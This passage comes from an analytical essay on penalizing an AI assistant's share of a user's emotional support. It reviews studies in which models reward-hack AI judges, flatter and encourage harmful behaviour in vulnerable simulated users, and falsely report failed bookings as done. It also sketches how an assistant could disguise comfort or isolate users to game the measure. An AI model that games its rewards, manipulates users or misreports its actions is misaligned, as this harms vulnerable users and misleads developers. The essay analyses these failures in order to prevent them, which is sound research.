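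The model learned to use a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Use of the two features most associated with good answers began to increase sharply at steps 68 and 116, and use of the two least associated with them at steps 460 and 478. This pattern is based on only six cases, but it suggests that an assistant would soon learn to phrase comfort as advice. Replies that both comfort and advise are common, and users often rate them well, so training would reinforce them even without the penalty.

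The trick can also make answers worse. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The version that learned to praise its own answers scored 36.1.

A better judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy checklists for medical and scientific answers. Either a weak or a strong AI judge decided which items each answer met, and a panel of three more capable models checked the judge's decisions. With the weak judge, the proportion of newly credited items that the whole panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

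Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or covered a related idea instead. If a checklist included encouraging Maya to contact a specific person, a judge like this might accept "I'm sure there are people who care about you."

Even with the strong judge, AI graders that didn't use the checklist preferred the model's answers from before training. Training had mostly improved completeness, while accuracy, brevity and relevance had declined. A judge that counted every occasion of comfort perfectly would leave a similar gap, because S doesn't measure how much each one helped.

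### Learning to manipulate simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) was an early demonstration that models can learn to manipulate the people who rate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who asked for therapy, help with bookings, advice on risky choices or political opinions. In the therapy conversations, some users wanted approval for harmful behavior such as drug use or theft and gave a thumbs-up when they got it, so the model learned to encourage these users.

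The model did so even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded it, and it still behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. The researchers gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the model recognized them by these cues. Its scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity did not change. An assistant could likewise learn to treat people like Dan differently, and tests on typical users might not detect it.

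Blocking one form of manipulation sometimes led to another. In the booking task, the software often failed, and the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying and began to talk people out of booking. Similarly, if a filter stopped the assistant from telling Maya what to put in the survey, the assistant might learn to hint at it instead.

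The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A penalty on S would make such justifications more convincing, because sending Maya to her sister often is good for her. An assistant that had learned to turn her away could justify each refusal the same way.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found smaller effects when they trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful behavior became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Some relative increases were large, but the behavior usually remained uncommon. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and misleading claims in the other model's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The exception was the other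 model's social media posts, in which disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

In this study, what a model learned from simulated people also worked on real ones. Human participants preferred the trained model's sales pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). If a developer trained an assistant on a simulated Maya who filled in surveys, phrases that raised her reported human support might also raise the support the real Maya reports.

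### From these experiments to a share penalty

The evidence is strongest for hidden comfort, because a developer would probably use an AI judge to count comforting replies, and several experiments show models exploiting such judges. The trained models had at most 32 billion parameters, but larger models may not be less prone to this. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar rise in wrongly credited items with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers also often planted the flaws themselves, but Meta's chatbot learned to collect hearts by signing off with love, a flaw nobody had planted.

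*RLVER* is the closest existing example of training on comfort itself. It uses a simulated user's emotion score as the reward, taken directly from the simulation partly to keep the chatbot from exploiting a separate reward model. The chatbot could still game the score, which is a language model's estimate of how a person would feel. The score also covers only one conversation, whereas most of the routes that involve H take weeks.

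There is much less evidence for those slower routes. Williams and colleagues' main experiments used conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to 10 steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior increased no more than it had in the shorter conversations. An assistant may therefore struggle to learn how to influence a survey that Maya fills in three weeks later, or which replies lead her to call her sister. But it could learn almost immediately to phrase comfort as advice, because the count changes as soon as it writes the reply.

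## What would make the measure harder to game?

Tricks like phrasing comfort as advice succeed because nobody checks the developer's count against anything else. A developer could have someone else do the measuring, change what counts, or track other numbers alongside S. It could also try to remove the assistant's reason to influence the measurement, or leave S out of training.

### Let someone else do the measuring

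A university or regulator, rather than the company, could survey users. If it emailed them on random dates, the assistant couldn't arrange for Maya to answer during her sister's visit, or reminisce with her just before she filled in the form. It could also ask questions the developer hadn't used in training. If the developer trained on "How many times did a person comfort you last month?", the survey might ask whom Maya talked to the last time she was upset. An assistant that had learned to raise her answer to the training question might have much less effect on her answer to the new one.

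*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows how a separate measure can reveal gaming. The researchers trained a counseling chatbot on scores from a reward model and also tested it on MindEval, a separate benchmark. The reward kept rising during training, but performance on MindEval improved at first and then declined, which a developer watching only the reward would have missed. The chatbot had learned habits that the reward model scored highly, such as stacking several questions in one reply.

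An outside body can also keep surveying people who leave. If Dan quits, he drops out of the company's average, but the outside body still has his email address. His share is now 0/0, which is undefined, so the outside body would have to report him separately as someone who gets no support.

This remedy doesn't stop the assistant from turning people away, and it only partly solves the problem of exaggerated human support. If the assistant has persuaded Maya that a remark in the elevator was comfort, she will report it as comfort in any survey. Asking about events, such as when someone last spent ten minutes listening to her troubles, would help because the answers depend less on interpretation.

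The company would also have to give another organization a list of its users, and the results would arrive too slowly to guide most training. Survey questions used for years will probably end up in training data. Replacing them solves that problem but makes it harder to compare one year's results with the next.

### Count every AI, and comfort that comes with practical help

If B is the support Maya gets from other AI systems, the combined share for all AI is (A + B) / (A + B + H). If she moves 8 of her 16 troubles from the assistant to a rival's chatbot, this share stays at 16/40, or 40%, so the assistant gains nothing by sending her there.

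The company can't see B, so it has to ask Maya. It also becomes responsible for what its rivals do. If another company releases a clingy AI companion and Maya takes 10 extra troubles to it, the share rises to 26/50, or 52%, although the original assistant hasn't changed. Comparing two versions of the assistant on randomly assigned users mostly avoids this problem, because the rival's product affects both groups.

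The developer could count every conversation in which Maya is troubled, whatever form the reply takes. The assistant would then gain nothing by presenting reassurance as a numbered list of tips or giving it in the voice of a kindly innkeeper. This rule would also count some requests for practical help. It has to apply to Maya's conversations with people as well. Suppose it adds 10 exchanges with the assistant and 12 with people, such as the neighbor who comes to feed the cat and asks about her father. The assistant's share is then 26/62, or 42%. If the developer added only the assistant's 10, it would be 26/50, or 52%.

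The new rule also gives the assistant a reason to keep Maya from saying she is troubled. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in simulated conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of the researchers. When they chose replies that should make users agree more, signs of distress became 1.8 percentage points less common. But users' messages also became about three words shorter, and the researchers concluded that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

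### Numbers that should move together

A developer can check a falling share against other numbers. One is human support itself, H. Another is unmet need, the number of times someone wanted comfort and got none. A third is a direct measure of reliance. This table shows what each would probably do if Maya's share fell from 40% for five different reasons:

| What changes | Measured share | Reported human support | Unmet need | Reliance on AI |
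|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes 8 troubles to people instead | 20% | 32 | 0 | Lower |
| The assistant turns her away 8 times, and nobody steps in | 25% | 24 | 8 | Perhaps lower |
| The software misses 8 comforting exchanges | 25% | 24 | 0 | Same |
| She reports 8 slight contacts as support | 33% | 32 | 0 | Same |
| She takes 8 troubles to an AI that counts as an outside source | 20% | 24 | 0 | Same |

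Of the changes that would lower the assistant's share, the developer wants only the one in which Maya takes her troubles to people. If the assistant turns her away instead, her unmet need rises. If human support (H) stays at 24, the lower share hasn't brought her any more comfort from people. But if she exaggerates her human support, the share falls, H rises and unmet need stays at zero, just as they would if people had comforted her more. Only the measure of reliance can distinguish these two cases.

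Tracking H would also show when people who use AI only for practical tasks lose support from their friends, which the share can't detect.

Adding measures raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer checks four independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The extra measures are also only useful if the developer keeps them out of the reward. If the developer penalized unmet need, the assistant could lower it by convincing Maya that her worries were too small to bother anyone with.

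### Asking about dependence directly

Reliance could be measured with the LLM-D12, a questionnaire that Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) developed with 526 people in the UK. People rate twelve statements about the language model they use most, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six statements measure instrumental dependency, which is reliance on the model for tasks and decisions. The other six, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion," measure relationship dependency.

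The separate scores are useful because S concerns only emotional support. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) found the same two-part structure among 386 people in Spain. It points out that most rival questionnaires combine different kinds of reliance, so someone who uses AI to work faster can get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) explains that the scale measures dependency, not clinical addiction, so a high score isn't a diagnosis.

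Usage records can't replace these questions. In the UK sample, how people used their main model (how often, where, on what device and whether by voice) explained only 19% of the differences in relationship dependency.

However, the LLM-D12's only statements about being without the model concern decisions, and none covers whether Maya could get through a bad night. The emotional dependence scale in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) does cover whether people could bear to lose access to the chatbot. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes a statement about feeling that one had lost an important person if the AI disappeared.

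The LLM-D12 would also need changes before it could detect gaming. Its questions cover only a person's main model, so Maya's score might fall if she discussed her troubles with two chatbots instead of one. Yankouskaya and colleagues also surveyed people only once, so they don't know whether the score falls when someone relies on a model less. The score may not have much room to fall, since the average for relationship dependency was about 14 on a scale from 6 to 36, even though the survey included only people who used a model almost daily or depended on one significantly.

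### Taking the assistant away

A withdrawal test takes the assistant away from randomly chosen users for a time to see what they do, whereas people answering a questionnaire predict how they would manage without it. If Maya calls her sister during the test, she has someone else to turn to. If she lies awake and talks to nobody, she relied on the assistant more than its 40% share of her support network suggests.

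An audit of emotional reliance could use the fourteen-day experiment by Zhao and colleagues as a template. Their control group gave up AI for one day instead of not at all, partly so that the two groups would drop out at more similar rates and participants would be less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The audit would add questions about distress, unmet need and who provided comfort.

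Suppose that before a developer introduces the penalty, users who lose access to the assistant report distress 2 points higher than the control group on a ten-point scale. The penalty then lowers the average measured share from 40% to 25%. If the gap in distress is still 2 points in a second test, the assistant has probably gamed the measure. If the gap shrinks to 1 point and users confide more in friends, reliance has really fallen. The gap could also shrink because the assistant has turned users away so often that they no longer expect comfort from it. In that case, unmet need should have risen among users who still have the assistant.

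An unchanged gap doesn't prove gaming, since a habit built over two years may outlast the change that lowered the share. The developer would need to repeat the test some months later, preferably with different people, because taking the test may itself change how people behave. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the fourteen-day group reported spending less time on AI than the control group did. But the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference, so there is good reason to check behavior as well as answers.

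The test also has to block other companies' assistants, or Maya will switch to one of them. Zhao and colleagues' software blocked them only in the Chrome browser, so the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports of using assistants other than ChatGPT on their phones.

Cost isn't a serious obstacle for a large company. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, allowing for 20% dropout. Detecting a change of that size between two tests takes about four times as many people, or 2,500. At the rates they paid, participant payments would total at most about $163,000.

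The ethical problem is harder because users can become attached to an AI and grieve its loss. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied Reddit posts by people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared, and some described grief comparable to losing a person. When Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat, several users called the ban "absolute hell". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a beloved pet.

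People who post about a lost companion are probably more attached than most, and many of these losses were sudden and permanent. A test period without the assistant can instead be short and voluntary, with a known end date. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people showed more closure when they ended the relationship themselves, which suggests having a choice helps. Participants should be able to get the assistant back immediately, without losing money. Zhao and colleagues paid their fourteen-day group an $80 bonus only if they complied, which would pressure someone in distress to continue. Auditors could pay everyone in full and record when participants asked for the assistant back, since asking on the second night is itself a sign of reliance.

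Researchers should also exclude anyone at risk of suicide, and Dan might reasonably refuse to take part. The test would then tell the developer little about the people who rely on the assistant most. One partial solution is to ask users how much they would have to be paid to give up the assistant for two weeks, and to see whether that amount changes between versions. This survey would include people who would never agree to the test, although answers about hypothetical payments are unreliable.

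### Removing the reason to influence the answers

The remedies so far are meant to detect gaming, but the training objective could also be changed so that the assistant gains nothing by influencing Maya's answers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives two conditions for an event to be an instrumental goal, or a way to get reward: the system must be able to cause the event, and the event must increase the reward it observes. Both hold for Maya's survey answers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says more generally that human feedback may give an AI an incentive to control both the person and the channel that carries their feedback.

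A simple causal diagram shows two ways in which a reply can raise the human support that Maya reports:

```
reply --> Maya calls her sister --> real support ---+
  |                                                 +--> survey answer --> penalty
  +-----> what Maya counts as support --------------+
```

The developer wants to reward the upper path and ignore the lower one. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. When scoring an action, the training system sets the delicate part to the value it would have had under some default action, so the agent gets no credit for changing it.

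In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the long path earns 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, takes the short path and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent takes the long path, because the system scores its actions as if the person were still there. But if the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent will use the short path.

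For Maya, the delicate part would be what she counts as support. Suppose a reply praises her coworker's remark in the elevator, and she starts counting such remarks, so she reports 32 occasions of support from people instead of 24. If the assistant's own count stays at 16, ordinary training would credit the reply with lowering the assistant's share from 40% to 33%. A path-specific objective would use her old standard, under which she reports 24, so the reply would get no credit. A reply that leads her sister to comfort her three more times would still get credit for lowering the share to 16/43, or 37%.

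The penalty is supposed to work partly through Maya's social life, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. The assistant could get her to call her sister by making her feel guilty or by exaggerating how ill their father is. If the developer treats her whole social life as delicate, the assistant has no reason to manipulate her this way, but it also gets no credit for helping her reconcile with her sister. It can then lower its share only by comforting her less. So the developer has to let the assistant get credit for helping her find real support, and find another way to discourage it from using guilt and exaggeration.

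Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that experiments can't identify the quantities their method needs, except for effects over a single step. In Maya's case, the developer would need to know what she would have counted as support if the assistant had replied differently but her month had otherwise been the same. She lives through only one version of the month, so the developer would have to simulate the other.

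An assistant can also influence users without having an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news recommender from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's study of hidden incentives, treating readers' preferences as delicate. Preferences still changed, but more slowly, and the recommender lost no meaningful accuracy. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, an assistant might praise Maya's coworker only because users like warm replies, and her answers would still change. The method also did nothing about which readers stayed, because the researchers hadn't treated that as delicate. To stop an assistant from driving Dan away, a developer would have to treat whether users stay as delicate too.

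*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) penalizes the change in a user's preferences, whatever caused it. The recommender earns reward when a user likes what it shows, but also for how much the user would have liked the same items with their original preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations. A recommender that changes people's tastes to fit what it shows scores badly on the last two.

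In their simulation, the penalty raised the score based on original preferences from about 0 to 6.2 and the score based on random recommendations from −1.1 to 4.6. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.5 to 5.3, though the researchers call this loss slight. They had also designed the simulated users so that manipulation would be rewarded.

For an assistant, the penalty could apply to changes in whom Maya prefers to confide in. This would discourage the gradual shift toward AI that Shi and colleagues found in the 28-day trial, even if that shift were only a side effect. But changes have to be measured against a baseline, and if that baseline is her original preferences, the assistant loses reward for helping her become more willing to confide in her sister. A better baseline would be how people's preferences develop without the assistant, which withdrawal tests could help estimate.

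Later work suggests that no baseline is entirely satisfactory. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for an AI whose users' preferences can change. Each one either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best action. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot that serves a user's initial preferences may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses at the start, even if he would later have come to question them. Similarly, if Dan started out convinced that his brother didn't want to hear from him, an assistant trained this way might help him keep believing it.

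### Measuring the share without training on it

The developer could also leave S out of the reward and use it only to judge new versions before release. Training would then never directly reinforce a reply for lowering the measured share, so the assistant would have much less opportunity to learn tricks like disguising comfort as tips. The developer would also need to measure S for only a sample of users.

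Zhu and colleagues' work on the mental health chatbot supports this distinction. They used one combined score, based on predictions of user behavior, both to choose among ready-made replies and to train models. Agreement with the chatbot raised the score. Choosing replies by the score made simulated users agree more, as intended, but agreement fell in every trained model where it changed. Replies from the model trained by reinforcement learning also averaged 253 words instead of 116, and the extra text added little. The researchers warn that a score can be safe for choosing among replies but unsafe as a training target.

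One objection is that developers will still optimize against the share, only more slowly, by releasing whichever version has the lowest share. Zhu and colleagues also found that choosing from more candidate replies raised the predicted chance that users would come back. The gain grew from 1.0 percentage point with two candidates to 3.7 with 64 and showed no sign of leveling off. Staff who see the results will also adjust the next version's training to improve them.

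Some of the apparent improvement will be luck. If ten equally good versions have measured shares that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest measurement will average about 3 points below the true value. Testing the chosen version again on new users corrects for luck but not for tricks, which will work on the new users too.

Still, choosing among ten versions a few times a year gives the developer far less opportunity to find tricks than scoring thousands of replies in training. The developer can reduce that opportunity further by using S only to block a release, for example if the share rises or human support falls, and not to rank the versions that pass. An outside body could reserve one measure, such as the withdrawal test, for occasional audits whose detailed results the training team doesn't see.

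*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues for the opposite approach, turning long-term measurements of users into constraints or rewards, because current training considers only people's immediate preferences. If training rewards only immediate approval, it may keep producing assistants that encourage reliance. A release test can reject those assistants, but it can't train the next one to do better. A developer could partly address this by penalizing specific remarks in training, such as telling Maya that her family doesn't understand her, and then using S to check whether that was enough. The penalty would remove the most obvious encouragement to rely on the assistant, but it wouldn't reward the assistant for helping Dan find someone else to talk to.

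## Is a smaller share always better for the person?

Suppose the penalty works as intended, and Maya now tells her sister about 8 of the 16 troubles she used to take to the assistant. The assistant's share of her support falls from 40% to 20%, but she still gets comfort 40 times a month. Whether she is better off depends on what her sister can give her that the assistant can't, and on what she would lose if the assistant changed or disappeared. For Dan, it also depends on whether anyone would take the assistant's place.

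### Support that goes both ways

When Maya calls her sister about their father, her sister can talk about her own fears, and may call Maya the next week. The assistant has no troubles to bring to Maya. S measures only the support Maya receives, so it leaves out whatever she gains from being needed.

Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22. One had become irritated when friends were slow to reply, because the chatbot always answered at once. Another wondered why anyone would talk to a person who might disagree with them after finding something that always agreed. The interviewers wonder how it affects young people when their friends stop coming to them for support. They cite research suggesting that talking through problems with friends can strengthen a friendship and does more good than harm.

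In a survey by the Rithm Project, nearly half of the teenagers who used chatbots for emotional support turned to them more often than to people. If "more often" means they sought comfort from chatbots on more occasions, AI's share of these teenagers' support is above 50%.

### When the company changes the assistant

S is also the fraction of support a person would lose if the assistant shut down. Maya would lose 16 of her 40 occasions of support, and Dan would lose all 20 of his. People die and move away too, but Maya is unlikely to lose both her sister and her friend on the same day, whereas a company can change an assistant for millions of users at once.

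*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases since February 2023 in which a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship. In 11 of them the AI disappeared, usually because the whole service closed. In 20 cases the company gave users no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered them no help with the change, such as a way to export their conversations.

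For 19 of the cases, the researchers used software to detect distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the three months before each change and the two weeks after it. In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds of suicidal language by about 11%. When the change removed or restricted part of the relationship, the odds of suicidal language rose by 46% relative to the other cases. When the company offered no help with the transition, the odds of expressing loneliness rose by 49% relative to cases where it did.

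These figures describe language on forums, not diagnoses, and forum users may not be typical. The researchers also left out most changes that hadn't provoked complaints. Some of the distress faded within the two weeks, so the data don't show lasting harm.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts, which covers two of the best-known changes. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and the proportion of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder, and the proportion rose from 20% to 33% even though OpenAI had announced the release. De Freitas thinks that attachment to an AI isn't bad in itself and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them exposed to the company's decisions. OpenAI restored GPT-4o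 after the protests, then scheduled its final shutdown for February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*.

This is a good reason to keep the share low before a company changes anything, but also a reason not to lower it suddenly. In five of Do and colleagues' cases, the company kept the service running but restricted what users could say or do with the AI, and the researchers classed all five as interrupting the relationship. Dan might experience retraining under a share penalty as a similar interruption. The app would still open, but the assistant he talked to every night would have become reserved. A developer could reduce this risk by introducing the penalty gradually or applying it only to new users.

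### Few confidants and heavy use

The Character.AI study's results don't support the claim that heavy use is bad for people who have few others to talk to, though it might be. Stanford HAI linked intense use to poor well-being among users with small networks when it announced the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the researchers averaged 1,131 users' answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. They measured network size by the number of human confidants. Their measure of intensity combined time spent and number of chatbots with attitudes, such as being proud to use them. The regressions imply these differences in well-being, on a seven-point scale:

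| Difference between users | Difference in well-being |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more human confidants | +0.51 |
| One standard deviation more intensive use, with a small network | +0.36 |
| One standard deviation more intensive use, with a large network | +0.14 |
| Using chatbots mainly for company | -0.22 |

("Small" and "large" here mean one standard deviation below and above the average.)

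More intensive use went with higher well-being, especially among people with small networks. People who used chatbots mainly for company reported lower well-being, but the gap was about the same whatever the size of their network. The data favored, by a factor of about 6.5, a model in which network size made no difference to this gap. People with fewer confidants were more likely to seek company from chatbots, but the researchers found no sign that this made up for the confidants they lacked.

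The result most relevant to emotional support is that, among people who used chatbots mainly for company, each standard deviation increase in willingness to confide in them was associated with well-being about 0.3 points lower. This supports the penalty, but the pattern was not clear when the researchers instead classified users by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

The researchers surveyed each person only once, so unhappiness may lead people to confide in chatbots rather than the reverse. The well-being score also includes questions about loneliness and support, which inflates its link with the number of human confidants. Everyone in the study used Character.AI, so the results can't show whether someone like Dan would be better off without a chatbot.

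### Nobody else to tell, or nobody safe

Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how many people are in Dan's position. In September 2025, the polling company asked 353 US adults who had used AI for mental health or emotional support whether they could confide in anyone else about their mental health if chatbots were no longer available. About 53% said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22% said they routinely saw a professional, and 17% said they would have nobody. The remaining 8% said they didn't use a chatbot for this, and excluding them raises the 17% to 19%.

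The margin of error is 6.8 percentage points, and the question measures perceived support. Someone with nobody to tell about panic attacks may still have a colleague who consoles them after a bad meeting. Even so, a penalty that made the assistant less comforting would leave a sizable minority of these users with no obvious alternative source of comfort.

Others have people around them who make things worse. In a study of older couples, Hsieh and Hawkley found that people who considered their marriages aversive tended to feel lonely. Women who got neither support nor strain from their husbands were also lonelier than women in supportive marriages, but this wasn't true of men. S can make a bad marriage look useful, because if a controlling husband starts quarrels and then consoles his wife, each consolation adds to H and lowers the assistant's share.

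Some people have friends they could call but prefer not to. One young adult Hopelab interviewed used to confide in a friend about trouble with a partner, but turned to a chatbot out of respect after the friend went through a breakup and didn't want to hear about such conflicts. Others feared that people would judge them or use their secrets against them. A Black woman talked to ChatGPT about microaggressions because her best friend, who was white, wouldn't understand. Someone estranged from their family used AI for the advice an adult relative might have given.

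A share penalty would treat each of these choices as a problem to reduce. It also wouldn't account for the burden on the people who take over. If Maya's sister is already caring for their father, she may not be able to manage 8 more of Maya's troubles a month.

People's preferences aren't always well informed. One interviewee believed that nobody else could see a ChatGPT log and that deleting it removed any risk, overlooking the company that stores it. The same kind of product can also affect people differently. In the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, one user says chatbots help more than humans do during panic attacks, while another reports no longer talking to their husband. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, only participants who had wanted an AI rated its support clearly above a stranger's, which suggests that the choice itself matters.

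### One spouse or one chatbot

Walter, a hypothetical retired man, gets comfort 20 times a month, always from his wife. An assistant's share of his support is 0%, the best possible score, while the assistant's share of Dan's is 100%, the worst. Yet each has only one source of support and would have no support without it.

*Emotionships* (Cheung, Gardner and Anderson, 2015) discusses men like Walter. It cites a review finding that men's health tends to suffer more than women's after bereavement or divorce, and suggests this may be because men typically confide only in their wives.

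In two online studies, with 67 and 178 people after exclusions, participants named up to four people they would turn to for each of seven emotional needs, such as calming anxiety or easing sadness. People were more satisfied with their lives if they had someone to turn to for more of these needs, and if more of the people they named served only one need. This held after the researchers accounted for loneliness and the quality of the relationships. Having more people for each need made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to come from having different people for different needs rather than from having more people.

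The studies covered only human relationships, and they can't show that spreading needs across several people makes someone happier, since happier people may find it easier to keep several friends. If the pattern extends to AI, an assistant that Maya uses mainly for anxiety at 3 a.m. might be a useful specialist, whereas Dan's assistant has to meet all of his needs.

A developer could measure concentration by squaring each source's share of a person's support and adding the results. A single source gives 1, and four equal sources give 0.25. Suppose that in Maya's original month, the assistant comforts her 16 times, her sister 12 times, her friend 8 times, her father 3 times and her old roommate once. Her concentration is 0.30. If she then takes 8 of her troubles to her sister instead of the assistant, the assistant's share falls to 20% but her concentration rises to 0.34, because half of her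 support now comes from her sister.

Penalizing concentration instead of S would reward the assistant for taking over up to half of the support Walter now gets from his wife. If he took 5 of his 20 troubles to the assistant instead of to her, his concentration would fall from 1 to 0.63, and it would keep falling until the assistant provided half of his support.

Concentration probably explains much of the fragility, since anyone with a single source of support can lose it. Dan's support is no more concentrated than Walter's, but his position is worse because his source is an AI. A company can change the AI overnight, and the AI doesn't confide in Dan the way Walter's wife confides in Walter. In the trial with first-year students, texting another student reduced loneliness, but talking to a chatbot didn't.

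### Exempting people with little support

The simplest way to protect people who have few others to turn to is to exempt them from the penalty. Suppose the developer exempts anyone who gets comfort from people fewer than 4 times a month. Rosa gets comfort 16 times a month from the assistant and 4 times from people, which is one too many for the exemption. With a weight of 10, the assistant loses 8 points for its 80% share. If people comfort Rosa one time fewer, she becomes exempt and the penalty drops to zero.

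The exemption therefore creates an incentive to keep Rosa isolated. Talking her out of one call to a friend would earn 8 points, while persuading her to make one more would earn about 0.4. The exemption also creates an incentive for the assistant to stop Dan from making friends, because the penalty would jump from zero to more than 8 the fourth time someone comforted him in a month.

Phasing the penalty in gradually makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the weight rises steadily from 0 at zero human occasions to 10 at 8. Rosa's penalty is then 4.0 points with 4 human occasions and about 3.2 with 3, so the assistant is still penalized less when she loses one.

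A developer could instead decide on exemptions based on each user's first month and never revise them, so the assistant would gain nothing by isolating anyone later. But someone whose husband dies in the second year wouldn't qualify, and rechecking users every year would bring back the incentive to isolate them. Permanently exempting Dan would also remove the assistant's only reward for helping him find someone. He would get little in return, because withholding comfort doesn't lower the assistant's share of his support while H is zero.

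### Penalizing a fall in human support, or setting a floor

The developer could ignore the assistant's share and penalize only a drop in human support below its starting level, H₀. The reward becomes R − u × max(0, H₀ − H), where u is the penalty for each lost occasion. Because A doesn't appear in the formula, the assistant gains nothing by turning Maya away unless people then comfort her more. This comes closer to penalizing displacement. It would also detect a loss that S misses, such as when someone stops calling friends because the assistant answers their practical questions.

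However, the formula depends entirely on H, which the developer can't see. It also doesn't penalize growing reliance that leaves H unchanged. If Maya took 100 troubles a month to the assistant and still took 24 to people, the assistant's share would be 81% and the penalty zero. Human support also sometimes falls for good reasons. If the woman with the controlling husband leaves him, she loses the comfort he gave her, so the penalty gives the assistant a reason to encourage her to stay.

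Another option is to keep the share penalty and add a floor for total support. The reward becomes R − wS − v × max(0, T − (A + H)), where T is the floor and v is the penalty for each missing occasion. Suppose Maya's floor is 40, her current total. If the assistant turns her away 8 times, the share penalty falls by 1.5 points, but any v above about 0.19 outweighs that gain when nobody else steps in. If people help with all 8 troubles, the total stays at 40 and the floor adds no penalty.

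This table compares the penalties for Maya, with w = 10 and u = v = 0.5. The last column uses a 30% target that she chose, so only the part of the share above 30% counts.

| What happens | Share penalty | Fall in H only | Share penalty plus floor | Her own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| People take on 8 troubles | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| The assistant turns her away 8 times, and nobody steps in | 2.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
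| Her friend moves away, and people comfort her 8 fewer times | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Her father recovers, and she needs half as much comfort | 4.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 1.0 |

Only the floor penalizes turning her away. But the floor and the penalty on a fall in H both impose their largest penalties when her father recovers, because neither accounts for her needing less comfort. An optimizer could avoid these penalties by keeping her worried about her father's health.

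In theory, the developer could fix this by setting a minimum for the proportion of her needs that somebody meets. If she wants comfort 20 times and gets it 20 times, that need is fully met. But the developer would have to ask how often she wanted comfort, and the assistant could influence that answer too.

### Letting users choose

Since people want different things, the developer could let each user set a target share. Maya might choose 30%, and Dan might choose 100% for now. Like an exemption, Dan's target protects him, but it doesn't depend on H, so the assistant gains nothing by keeping him from other people.

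Some users already set their own limits. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a woman who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion and is working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to 8. She chose this reduction with help from someone who knows her, and it lets her keep the companion, though someone else might think 8 hours is still far too many. A gradual target is also less abrupt than the changes that distressed users on Reddit.

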